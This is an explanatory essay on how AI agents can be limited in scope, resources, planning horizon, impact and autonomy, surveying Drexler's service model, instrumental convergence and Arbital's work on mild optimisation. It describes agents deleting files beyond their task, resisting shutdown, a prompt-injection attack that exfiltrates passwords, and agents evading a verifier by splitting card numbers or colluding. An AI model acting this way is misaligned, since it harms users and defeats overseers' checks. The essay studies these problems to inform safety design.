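# Dimensions of boundedness for AI systems: task scope, resources, planning horizon, impact and autonomy

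## What it means to limit an AI system in five ways

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the software around the model carries them out. A limit on an agent restricts one of five things: the work it may do (its task scope), what it may consume (its resource budget), how far in the future an outcome can be and still influence its choices (its planning horizon), how much it changes in the world (its impact), and how much it does without a person's approval (its autonomy). Engineers, regulators and safety researchers all propose such limits, and they often use the single word "bounded" for all of them. The word doesn't specify which limits apply, and an agent can have a tight limit in one respect and none in another.

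The term "agent" has no settled definition, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, says. The short definition in common use, which *Inference after coding agents* (2026) takes from Willison, is that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program called the harness runs the loop. It sends the model a text containing the standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the user's permissions allow the call, the harness executes it and sends the result back to the model, which then picks the next call. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer.

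*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) uses feedback to separate agents from single calls to a model and from fixed scripts, which do not revise their behaviour as observations change. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents by when their steps are decided. He compares an agent with a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of servers in a desired state. The operator works unattended, but a developer wrote its corrective steps beforehand and could inspect them before switching it on. An agent decides its steps while it runs, so there is no finished plan to inspect beforehand, and this is much of the reason for limiting it.

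### One assignment, five dimensions

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to cut its cloud storage bill. The firm lets the agent edit one folder, spend up to 50 dollars, run for up to six hours and delete up to 200 files. A person must approve any permanent deletion and any change to the firm's storage plan.

*Task scope* is the set of goals, objects and actions that the assignment authorises. Here the goal is a lower bill, the object is the folder, and the actions include compressing, moving and deleting files. People write down only part of the scope and leave the agent to infer the rest. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers both parts in its formal definition. An action is out of scope if the prompt does not authorise it, "explicitly or implicitly", and if it also either changes something or reads from a place that the researchers marked as sensitive in advance.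 A plan that the agent never carries out does not count. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files: two pieces of junk, two project files, and an old file with the only copy of the firm's production credentials. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four coding agents in the illustration tidied the folder but destroyed the credentials.

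A *resource budget* caps the computation, tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), money, tool calls or running time that a system can use. The storage agent has two caps, 50 dollars and six hours. A budget doesn't limit the consequences of the system's actions, since even a destructive action like deleting a database can use very few resources.

The *planning horizon* is how far in the future an outcome can be and still influence the system's choice of action. The firm's assignment doesn't set one. The six-hour cap limits only how long the agent runs. During those six hours it can still choose a step for its effect on next year's bill, while a program that runs for years can choose every step for its effect in the next second. To limit the horizon, the firm would need an agent that gives no weight to outcomes after a certain point, such as the next monthly bill. The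 planning horizon is also different from the "task time horizon" reported by the evaluation organisation METR, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take skilled humans.

*Impact* is the size of the difference the system makes to the world, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is needed to separate the agent's effects from other changes, such as a fall in the bill because the storage provider cut its prices during the run. The firm's cap of 200 deletions is a rough proxy for impact, since deleting 200 duplicate photographs matters less than deleting one file of credentials. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade a related property, efficacy, by combining how much control the agent has over its environment with how consequential that environment is. On their scale,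 slight control over physical objects ranks the same as considerable control in a setting where people must act on the agent's output before anything happens.

*Autonomy* is how far the system chooses and carries out actions without a person's approval. IMDA describes four levels. At the lowest, a person reviews every action. At the second, a person approves only significant steps, and at the third, only critical steps and failures. At the highest, a person only audits the record afterwards. The storage agent is somewhere in the middle. IMDA treats autonomy separately from the range of actions open to an agent because the two are easy to confuse. For example, a software-engineering agent that may read any file without asking, but not write to any, has a lot of autonomy but few powers. Another that may browse the web and modify files has wide powers, but little autonomy if a person must approve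 each step.

A system can have a tight limit on any one of the five dimensions and no limit on the other four.

| Dimension | The storage agent's limit | A system limited in this respect only |
|---|---|---|
| Task scope | One named folder | A program that may trade a single currency and nothing else, with unlimited funds, positions held for decades and nobody approving orders that move the market |
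| Resource budget | 50 dollars, six hours | An agent with one dollar to spend and the administrator's password to everything a firm runs |
| Planning horizon | None | A controller in unsupervised charge of all a city's utilities, which picks each action for its effect over the next second |
| Impact | 200 deletions | An agent that may attempt anything, for any length of time, inside a sealed simulation that its owners can reset |
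| Autonomy | Approval for permanent deletions and plan changes | A question-answering model that advises on any subject and takes no action itself |

The last row can still involve harm, because a great many people can act on bad advice. But as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, a financial adviser that recommends trades is very different from one that executes trades worth millions.

Real systems are seldom this extreme, but they too can be more limited in one dimension than in another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four systems from 0 to 5 on several scales. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets a 3 for autonomy, the same as the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. For efficacy, AlphaGo gets a 1 and Claude a 3, because AlphaGo's actions affect only the game. Waymo's driverless car has the highest scores for both autonomy and efficacy, a 4 on each, but it scores lower for generality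 (2) than ChatGPT-3.5 (3), a chatbot that could take no action online. These scores are the judgement of two researchers, so a difference of one point is weak evidence. Their generality scale measures the range of tasks a system *can* do, whereas task scope is the range of tasks somebody has authorised it to do.

### Cannot, may not, not disposed to

Saying that the storage agent "is limited to" the named folder could describe three different situations. The firm might have issued credentials that open only this folder, so the agent *cannot* edit files elsewhere. The credentials might instead open everything the firm owns, with instructions to stay in the folder, in which case the agent can edit files elsewhere but *may not*. Or training might have left the model with a strong tendency to leave alone any file that nobody mentioned, in which case it is *not disposed* to edit files elsewhere,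 whether or not anyone has forbidden it.

Foster stresses that an agent's ability to delete a database does not authorise it to do so in pursuit of every goal. Likewise, the agent that destroyed the credentials had the ability to do so but not the authority. Qu and colleagues call this a problem of authorisation rather than capability, because the agent was fully competent at its task.

Saying that an AI system "cannot" do something may mean that the model lacks the skill or that its surroundings block the action. A missing skill is an unreliable limit because the next model may have it. A block in the surroundings lasts only until somebody changes them, which happens more often than one might think. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that adding tools or memory to the same underlying model can turn it into a very different kind of agent.

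*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the claims developers use to argue that a system is safe enough to use. Some claims rest on control, such as disabling the network or permitting only approved tools. Others rest on something intrinsic to the system, and this category includes both inability and refusal. Grouping those two together seems a mistake for present purposes. A model that refuses a request still has the ability to comply, and a different wording or a long enough run may bring that ability out, which cannot happen if the model lacks it.

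IMDA advises firms to make prohibited actions impossible wherever they can. If an agent should not use some tool, the firm should withhold the tool rather than only write a prompt against using it. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) explains why by distinguishing containment guaranteed by the software's structure from interception that works with some probability. When code removes an unauthorised action from the list of available actions, the action stays off the list whatever the model does. However, the guarantee covers only what the code checks. File permissions will keep the storage agent inside its folder but will not stop it from deleting the wrong file there.

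### Specifying, measuring and enforcing

Any limit raises the questions of how to specify, in words or code, what counts as staying within it, how to measure whether the system did so, and how to enforce it when the system would otherwise cross it.

Limiting an AI system to a named folder is easy. A file path specifies the limit, a log of every write measures compliance, and file permissions enforce it. Commercial products already use limits like this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found 16 production systems with settings that restrict access to files, tools, networks, code repositories, cloud resources and credentials. The simplest settings offer a choice between preset modes, such as "workspace-write" and "danger-full-access" in OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

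The firm's other limits have different weaknesses. The fifty-dollar limit is clearly specified, but the spending may be measured too late. Foster describes an agent that monitors a cloud deployment and responds to an anomaly by renting more machines and calling paid services, with the cost becoming visible only after the agent has overspent. He concludes that the limit has to be enforced in advance, by predicting the spending and stepping in before the money is gone. The limit of 200 deletions is easy to measure and enforce but poorly specified, because the number of files is a bad proxy for the harm. Under the approval rule, software can hold an action until a person clicks "approve", and can log the click, but it is much harder to tell whether the person thought about it. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has performed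 reliably before.

### An older sense of "bounded"

In economics and earlier AI research, "bounded" usually has a different meaning. The economist Herbert Simon introduced *bounded rationality* to describe real decision-makers, who have limited time, information and ability to deliberate. They cannot compare every option, so they *satisfice*, which means they search until they find an option that meets a preset aspiration level and then stop.

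In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian turned the idea into a standard for designing machines. They start from perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility given the available information. No real machine can meet that standard in a non-trivial environment, because computing the best action takes time. A weaker standard, calculative rationality, requires only that the machine eventually arrive at what would have been the right choice when it began deliberating. A chess program could meet this standard even if it took 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to move. A third standard, metalevel rationality, requires the machine to choose the best sequence of computations before each action, but making that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

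Their own proposal, *bounded optimality*, defines optimality for programs rather than actions. For a machine *M* and an environment *E*, the bounded-optimal program is the one that achieves the highest utility in *E* of all the programs *M* can run. This utility already reflects the effect of time spent computing. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Computational Limits*, illustrates the trade-off with an algorithm that improves its answer the longer it runs, while delay makes every answer worth less. In its example, the agent should compute for about 2.5 units of time and then act. If it computes for more than 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its first guess.

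The limits described so far are constraints a designer has to work within, whereas a safety limit is deliberately imposed on a system that could otherwise do more. Bounded optimality offers no protection by itself. In the storage agent's case, the bounded-optimal program for 50 dollars and six hours is whichever program cuts the bill the most with those resources. If deleting the credentials saves a cent and the utility function assigns no value to them, that program deletes them.

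### Three views of what limits can do

People who agree on all of these distinctions still disagree about whether imposed limits can make very capable systems safe. Eric Drexler, who pictures advanced AI as a collection of bounded services, and others with similar views hold that useful work divides into tasks with definite ends, so developers can get the capability they need without building a system that pursues open-ended goals. A more pessimistic group expects capable systems to push against their limits, partly because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give reason for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. A third position, familiar from computer security, is that code outside the model should decide which actions can take effect, so that nobody has to rely on the model's dispositions. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise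 AI* takes a similar position.

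## The view that useful AI can be built from bounded tasks

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case for building useful AI from bounded tasks. Drexler starts from how people produce AI systems. Researchers and engineers develop and test a system, release a fixed version and later replace it with a better one. Customers want the system to do things for them, such as translate a text or steer a car. Much of the earlier writing on AI risk instead imagined a single superintelligent agent that outperforms people at every intellectual task, pursues its own goals in the world and keeps rewriting itself to pursue them better.

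Eric Drexler calls these bounded tasks services, and typical services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". He uses *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS, to mean a collection of services that can cover any task people want done. The collection can grow to do this because developing a new service is also a service. The collection as a whole is then generally intelligent, and no single system in it needs open-ended goals or the ability to do everything.

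### Why a small task gives no reason to seek power

Drexler's most frequent example is translation. A translation system takes a text in one language and produces a text in another. More knowledge would make it better, since a chemistry textbook is hard to translate without knowing some chemistry, and Drexler sees no limit to how much knowledge could help. But however much the system knows, its task ends when it has produced the translation.

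The obvious worry is instrumental convergence, which might lead even a system with a modest goal to gather resources and resist shutdown. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a machine that has to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. The thesis allows a brilliant machine to have a small goal that it finishes in a minute, though people tend to cite it as a warning that such a machine could have a terrible goal. A machine with a goal that small gains nothing from protecting itself for next week or buying more servers, and time spent on either would make it worse at its task.

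Minsky's example also shows why a narrow subject is not enough to bound a task. Chess is a very narrow subject, but more computation may always improve play. The argument therefore depends on limits on resources and time as well as on scope.

Drexler also argues that stronger optimisation can make a bounded system safer. A racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers, because its designers gave up everything that did not make it faster. Similarly, if the developers of a translation system penalise the use of computation, then the harder they optimise, the less capacity the system has for anything besides translation. Drexler concludes that such components will have no spare capacity for planning world domination.

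This holds only under Drexler's conditions. The objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and must penalise resource use and unintended effects. These conditions cover task scope, budget and planning horizon, and the penalty also covers impact. Without the penalty, harder optimisation would make losses like that of the storage agent's credentials more likely. Somebody must therefore work out in advance what people would object to. Drexler suggests that developers train a separate model to predict human approval and disapproval, using news, law, fiction, advice columns and other records of how people judge actions.

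### Self-improvement as development work

An AI system that designs better AI systems could set off rapid, repeated improvement. Drexler thinks this could plausibly happen without the self-rewriting agent that many writers have assumed. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks people now do in AI research, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything or one that modifies itself. The whole field speeds up as AI systems help to build other systems and developers test the results.

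He adds that in the usual story of a runaway agent, the system becomes good at AI development before it becomes good at seizing power. Its developers would therefore have a powerful development tool while it was still harmless, and they could put it to ordinary use instead of confining it to an agent.

People would supervise some parts of this process more closely than others. Drexler thinks basic research can run fast with little guidance because it yields algorithms and components that do not act on the world, while applications need a good deal of guidance. Autonomy would therefore be only loosely limited in basic research, which sets the pace for the rest of the process.

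An earlier report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), compares two paths from a harder starting point, where developers already have opaque systems capable of open-ended improvement and nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent.

| Path to an unsafe agent | Path to low-risk tools |
|---|---|
| Improvement is open-ended and unguided | Improvement is measured and repeatable |
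| It produces a superintelligent system | It produces superintelligent learners that contain very little information |
| The system gains broad knowledge of the world | Developers teach the learners specialised knowledge |
| It develops explicit long-range goals | The resulting systems explore solutions to given problems |
| It plans action on a global scale | They compute with assigned resources |
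| It uses effective means to carry out its plans | They finish their tasks by delivering answers |

Developers get onto the safer path by distillation, in which they have the opaque system produce the smallest version of itself that can still learn a broad set of test tasks. Vocabulary takes up a lot of room and is easy to teach again later, so a minimal version leaves it out, along with most of history and biology. Specific plans for acting in the outside world depend on such facts and should disappear with them. Developers then teach each copy only what its job requires, and they can restart it from a saved state between jobs so that it does not accumulate knowledge. Drexler admits that it can be extremely hard to judge what such a system could infer from samples of everyday information.

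By 2019 he relied much less on keeping systems ignorant, as the translation example shows. Large language models then moved development further from distillation, because developers train them on enormous amounts of general text. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general model now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions, and developers specialise it afterwards with further training or prompts. He has since argued that this fits his account, because general ability turned out to be easy to direct at narrow work. But he has granted that general agents now look easier to build than he had thought, and that a model without goals can take on the role of an agent with goals if prompted.

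This weakens the racing-car argument more than the others. It depended on developers removing whatever a task did not need, but a translation service that runs on a general language model still has all the model's other abilities.

### Large projects, with people choosing the plan

Drexler argues that a goal as large as curing cancer could be divided into bounded tasks for different AI systems. Soares had warned that a superintelligent system given this goal might steal resources, spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating medical research as one task. It consists of developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money, reviewing competing proposals and treating patients. Regulators and legislatures oversee this work, and the human oversight that the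 law already requires would stay in place.

For planning, he describes a system for engineering design. One component discusses with the client what to build. Others turn the conversation into a technical specification, generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them. The client gets a set of proposals, and no component has the task of bringing about some state of the world.

A planner might still manipulate the client, and the safeguard against this depends on what developers reward. If an adviser is scored on the final outcome, the score for a message *m* is the sum, over every action *a* that the client might take, of *P*(*a* | *m*) × *E*[*U* | *a*], the probability that the message leads to the action times the action's expected value. A persuasive message can raise this score by changing *P*(*a* | *m*). Drexler would score each proposal by *E*[*U* | *a*] alone, its expected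 value if the client adopts it. Persuasion can't raise that score, because the chance of adoption isn't part of it. He concedes that competition may undo this safeguard, because developers competing for customers have reason to offer the most appealing advice.

People then choose among the proposals. Drexler expects them to hand over fast tactical decisions to AI, as in missile defence or financial trading, and to keep strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and allow time to think. This limits the planning horizon in an unusual way, because only the people hold the long-term goal. A plan may cover decades even though each service that contributed to it finished within an hour.

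The limit on autonomy is weaker than it sounds, though. His example of a slow, deliberate strategy is American nuclear strategy, which people have revised over decades but which still provides for an immediate and overwhelming counterstrike. If people approve such a strategy for an AI system to execute, they have approved the system's largest actions in advance.

### How services can turn back into an agent

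Drexler accepts that a set of services that can do anything can also do whatever a dangerous agent does. He writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, that coupled services may behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that somebody will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it. The 2015 report had already warned that safe components can make up a risky system.

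His defence is that developers would see small failures long before large ones and learn which arrangements to avoid. He also thinks collusion between services would be difficult if there were many of them, they had different knowledge and opposed tasks, and each kept no memory between jobs. When several critics check a proposal, one honest critic is enough to expose a deception.

Those conditions are easy to give up. A single call to a language model is a bounded service in Drexler's sense, like translation, because it takes in text, returns text and ends. But the harness that runs the storage agent feeds each result into the next call, and the loop as a whole pursues a goal for hours. Even though each call is bounded, the agent is bounded only if something limits the loop.

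### A conjecture about useful but limited ability

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, an early 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz looks for an approach that would help if nobody slows AI development and nobody learns in time how to make arbitrarily powerful systems safe. He pictures a space with one dimension for each capability. Systems above an upper boundary combine capabilities that could cause a catastrophe nobody can interrupt, while those below a lower boundary are not capable enough to deliver much of what people hope to get from superintelligence. He conjectures that systems between the two boundaries, in what he calls the Goldilocks zone, can safely provide the key benefits. These systems would be very strong in some capabilities and weak in others. His example of an existing system that fits is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

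Bounded AI in this sense may act for itself within a domain, unlike Tool AI, an older proposal for systems that only advise. Mateusz asks how large the system's effects could be inside and outside the domain, and whether people could interrupt them in each case. A system counts as bounded if the answers are enough to infer that using it will not cause unacceptable damage. The limits outside the domain must be stricter, because people usually control less of what happens there.

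One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on organoids, which are small lab-grown models of organs. The assistant might start a reaction that damages equipment, so a person or a non-AI program checks each experiment before it runs. To keep its effects inside the laboratory, he would deny it the skills to persuade people or copy itself elsewhere. The less certain people are about how large its effects could be, the more they need to be able to interrupt it. Interrupting it works only if they notice trouble before the damage becomes unacceptable.

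Of the five dimensions, Mateusz limits task scope (the domain), impact, and autonomy (people can step in). He sets no resource budget or planning horizon. Much of the boundedness depends on the model lacking certain skills, which the next model may have.

As evidence that an AI can have some capabilities without others, he cited the uneven abilities of models at the time. OpenAI's o1, for instance, could answer PhD-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe perfectly. He was unsure how long such gaps would last, and newer models have since replaced the ones he cites. The gaps also arose by accident, while his proposal requires developers to limit particular capabilities deliberately.

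That may be very hard in some of the domains where demand is greatest. Mateusz wants a software-engineering agent to be good at writing software but unable to plant security holes deliberately. But anyone who can find and repair a security hole knows a good deal about how to write one. He calls a domain high-risk when useful and harmful capabilities are this hard to separate, and says such domains are common. He leaves open whether the Goldilocks zone exists.

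### Separating the capabilities that a harm needs

If developers cannot remove a dangerous skill from an AI agent, they may still be able to deny the agent the data and tools that make the skill harmful. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) proposes building systems out of many bounded agents that communicate only through designed interfaces. Each agent has a limit on at least one of four things: its information, its computation, its authority (what it may do) and its affordances (what its tools let it do).

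The safety argument for bounded tasks is that many harms require several capabilities at once. For example, an assistant might read a user's private mail, browse the web and send messages. An attacker could put a sentence on a web page telling any AI that reads it to find the user's passwords and send them to the attacker's address. This is *prompt injection*, in which a system follows text as an instruction when it should treat it as data. If one model does all three jobs, only its own judgement can prevent it from sending the passwords.

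Hyland and colleagues would divide the work among several agents. One reads web pages in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to mail and no way to send anything. Another reads the mail and passes on only summaries that meet a restrictive contract. The agent that sends messages receives only approved text, and a verifier checks the transfers between agents. The sandboxed agent may still follow the attacker's instruction, but a password can leak only if the malicious request reaches the mail agent, the mail agent puts the password into a summary, and the verifier approves it. Designers can log, filter or block each of those steps.

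The capabilities are harder to separate than the example suggests. Anyone can send an email, so a mailbox contains untrusted content as well as private data, and the mail agent already has two of the three dangerous capabilities. Some tasks need all three. If the user wants to book a hotel from a web page, the verifier has to let the card number reach the hotel but not a fraudster. A person or a program must still tell the two apart, although that decision is now narrower and is recorded.

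Hyland and colleagues suggest that a system like this could be useful enough to compete with a single broad model. They point to firms and laboratories, which use division of labour to accomplish what none of their members could do alone. They also suggest that a general model could discover how to do a task and a bounded agent could then store and repeat the procedure, so the general model would not need permission to carry it out. They offer no experiments to support this, and they list a comparison with single-model systems as an open problem.

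Their limit on computation is a resource budget. Their limits on authority and affordances restrict task scope, and also restrict autonomy when an agent needs an approved plan before it can act. They set no separate limit on impact, and they limit the planning horizon only indirectly, through each agent's local goals. They also limit information, which is not one of the five dimensions but affects how much harm an agent can do within any of them.

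The proposal makes checking easier because each check is local. A verifier need not certify a whole intelligent system, only that a patch passes its tests or that a document supports a claim. The difficulty is that local guarantees do not automatically add up. If *P*<sub>1</sub> to *P*<sub>n</sub> are the contracts that the individual agents satisfy and *G* is the safety property that the whole system should have, then in general

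*P*<sub>1</sub> ∧ … ∧ *P*<sub>n</sub> ⇏ *G*

Every agent can keep its contract while the system as a whole is unsafe. Suppose the verifier's contract is to block any message that contains a full 16-digit card number. An agent can still leak the number by sending four messages with four digits each. Hyland and colleagues similarly warn that an agent may encode forbidden information in a permitted channel or hide instructions in a search query. Agents may also collude, or reassemble a dangerous set of capabilities by delegating to one another. The system's safety therefore depends on what each agent can pass on and to whom, which inspecting the agents one at a time can't establish.

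Adding a verifier helps less if it shares blind spots with the agent it checks. Suppose a coding agent writes a dangerous flaw into one program in ten, and a verifier misses one flaw in ten. If their errors are independent, one program in a hundred gets through with a flaw. If they have the same blind spots, it could be one in ten, as though there were no verifier. Running the same model in both roles makes shared blind spots more likely, so Hyland and colleagues want verifiers with different training data, tools or sources of evidence. They also call for composition theorems, which would state the conditions under which local guarantees still hold through delegation and execution. They write that without such theorems, modularity is "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee".

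## The view that capable systems press against their limits

Drexler's translation system gains nothing from extra servers as long as its objective penalises the computation it uses. Researchers who are more pessimistic about limits agree, but they attribute this almost entirely to the penalty. Without it, more servers would mean better translations, and the system would have a reason to get around a cap on servers. On their view, any limit is an obstacle to an optimiser unless its own objective gives it no reason to exceed that limit. A weak system stays within the limit because it can't find a way past, and they expect a more capable system to find one.

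### Drives that come with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He expects sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have certain drives, which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A system with almost any goal will usually do better if it understands and improves its own workings, and if it has more resources. It will do worse if someone changes its goal, corrupts the way it measures success, damages it or switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent all of these.

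Bostrom generalized this point into the thesis of instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a philosophical examination of the thesis, notes that Bostrom counsels humility about what a superintelligence would want but not about the means it would use, since he thinks the same means serve a wide range of ends. Limits tend to restrict those means. An agent could often achieve more by exceeding its resource budget or by acting before it receives required approval.

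Some of Bostrom's wording is compatible with Drexler's view. The encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* quotes Bostrom as saying that an agent would put a very high value on improving its own intelligence if its final goals are "fairly unbounded" and it could become the first superintelligence. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also mentions goals that would keep an AI small, such as using as few resources as possible. So a truly bounded goal might not produce the drives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts this but warns that a goal can look bounded when it is not.

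### Why a modest goal does not mean modest effort

Suppose an agent has to make ten paperclips. It scores 1 if at least ten exist at the end of the day and 0 otherwise, so an eleventh adds nothing to its score. The agent can't be certain that it has made ten, because it may have miscounted or some may be defective. Its expected score is therefore *p*, the probability of success. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the expected score, and raising it again to 0.9999 adds another 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent that maximises its expected score takes every available precaution that raises *p*. Such precautions include a recount, a better camera, a second factory in case the first one fails, and a lock that keeps people from switching the agent off before the day ends.

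Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, makes the same argument in *Task (AI goal)* using Disney's sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm and 0 otherwise. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick can't rule out a faulty camera or a corrupted memory. A careful reasoner never gives a claim about the world a probability of exactly 1 (statisticians call this Cromwell's rule), so another bucket always makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, and the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods. More generally, according to Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an agent will use all the energy it can reach if for every plan there is a slightly better one that takes one more erg, a tiny unit of energy.

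The broomstick's utility function is bounded in two senses. It is bounded in its *range* because it has a highest possible value, 1, and in its *domain* because it depends on only a limited part of the world, the water in one cauldron before 1pm. Drexler mostly means the domain when he describes tasks as bounded in scope and time. The workshop still floods because neither bound restricts the means. The broomstick can use everything in the building to raise the probability of one fact about one cauldron. The time bound removes any reason to gather resources for next week, but also any reason to avoid damage that happens after 1pm.

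Drexler's translation system avoids most of this. If its score depends only on the text it returns, it has no facts about the outside world to check or protect, and only more computation could improve the score.

### What a cost on effort changes

Penalizing the paperclip agent for effort makes it stop. Suppose the agent is certain to fail if it makes no checks, and each check cuts its chance of failure to a tenth but lowers its utility by 0.001.

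| Check | Probability of success afterwards | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | −0.0001 |

The agent stops after three checks. Any penalty above zero for each check will eventually stop it, but the penalty has to be scaled to the value of success. If success were worth 1,000 instead of 1, the agent would make six checks.

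This does address the flooded workshop, and Drexler's penalty on computation is an example. But it covers only the effort that the designers count. If they penalise time on the agent's own processor, a check that runs on somebody else's computer adds no penalty. If the agent can alter the meter, it can lower the recorded effort without reducing the actual effort. The agent is still a maximiser, and it now searches for plans that score well on both the goal and the measure of effort, so a flaw in either can mislead it. Arbital similarly notes that an agent that tries to drive its impact as close to zero as possible may find strange ways to reduce the twentieth decimal place.

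### Agents that settle for enough

Herbert Simon's satisficers stop at the first option that is good enough, but that option need not be a moderate one. Suppose the broomstick may follow any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Arbital tentatively accepts this as a bounded task, because the rule no longer ranks a more laborious policy above a less laborious one. The broomstick may fill the cauldron and stop, but it may also flood the workshop, since both policies have an expected utility above 0.95.

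Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, adds that an agent able to rewrite itself has an easy way to meet its threshold, which is to become a maximiser. For any utility function *U*,

*E*[*U* | an agent maximises *U*] ≥ *E*[*U* | an agent satisfices *U*]

because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. If meeting the threshold requires a complicated plan, it may be simpler for the satisficer to turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser work out the plan.

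Armstrong's title overstates this argument. A satisficer that already expects to meet its threshold has no reason either to become a maximiser or to avoid becoming one. One of his readers did find a case where a satisficer has a reason to become one. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, and she enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. She would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too few. A maximiser would refuse the nine and so expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally can therefore meet her threshold only by becoming a maximiser. Another reader objected that she could just decide in advance to refuse the nine. She could, but she would then be playing the game as a maximiser would.

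Some of the disagreement in the comments on Armstrong's post came from defining "enough" in two ways. His satisficer sets a threshold on the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, which gives an expected ten. The other definition caps the value of the paperclips themselves, so that any beyond nine are worthless. An agent with that cap refuses the gamble, but it is still maximising a bounded utility function, so it will keep counting its nine paperclips as long as counting doesn't lower its expected utility.

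Yudkowsky argues that satisficing is not *reflectively stable*. A satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing, but it can also approve of others. Forbidding it to rewrite itself doesn't solve this, because it could build a maximiser as a separate machine, or add a step to its own planning that takes the highest-ranked option instead of a random good one. It is also unclear what such a ban would cover, since, as Arbital points out, even installing a thermostat forces part of the world toward a target.

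### Patches and the nearest unblocked strategy

Designers can also forbid each bad plan as they discover it, but Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this may not work. If an optimiser ranks plan *X* highest and the designers add a penalty that covers *X*, the new best plan is likely to be a similar one that falls just outside the penalty. In the storage example, if the firm bans deletion, its agent may move files into an archive that erases its contents after a day.

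Yudkowsky's illustration is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It tells jokes and takes out the rubbish until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, so it considers cocaine, and then a new drug that is not on any list. They penalise all forced drugging by the AI, so it plans to build a separate machine to do the drugging, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After each patch the AI is helpful again, and the programmers have reason to think they have fixed it. Finally it becomes too capable for them to edit, and notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

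The pattern needs some kind of search that finds a substitute when the designers block the system's first choice. It also needs a setting so varied that nobody can list all the substitutes. A designer who bans the centre square in tic-tac-toe can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent, but nobody can check all the ways to change a person's mood. Lastly, the pattern needs an objective that leaves out some of what people care about. Firms behave in much the same way when a new law bans a profitable practice and they move to the nearest legal one.

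Yudkowsky concludes that designers should list what a system may do instead of what it may not. If the system thinks of a new action, a list of forbidden actions allows it by default, while a list of permitted actions does not. This argument favors giving the storage agent permissions for only one folder over listing the deletions it may not make.

### Building a system that takes orders

Yudkowsky still considers bounded tasks worth pursuing. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a general AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. The alternative is a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. A task-directed system can ask its users about unclear cases, and its developers can limit its abilities to what the tasks require. It may also be easier to describe a safe way to cure cancer than to describe everything people value.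 Yudkowsky hopes that this approach would reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Such a system would still be dangerous because it would do whatever its users ordered, which may tempt them to misuse it.

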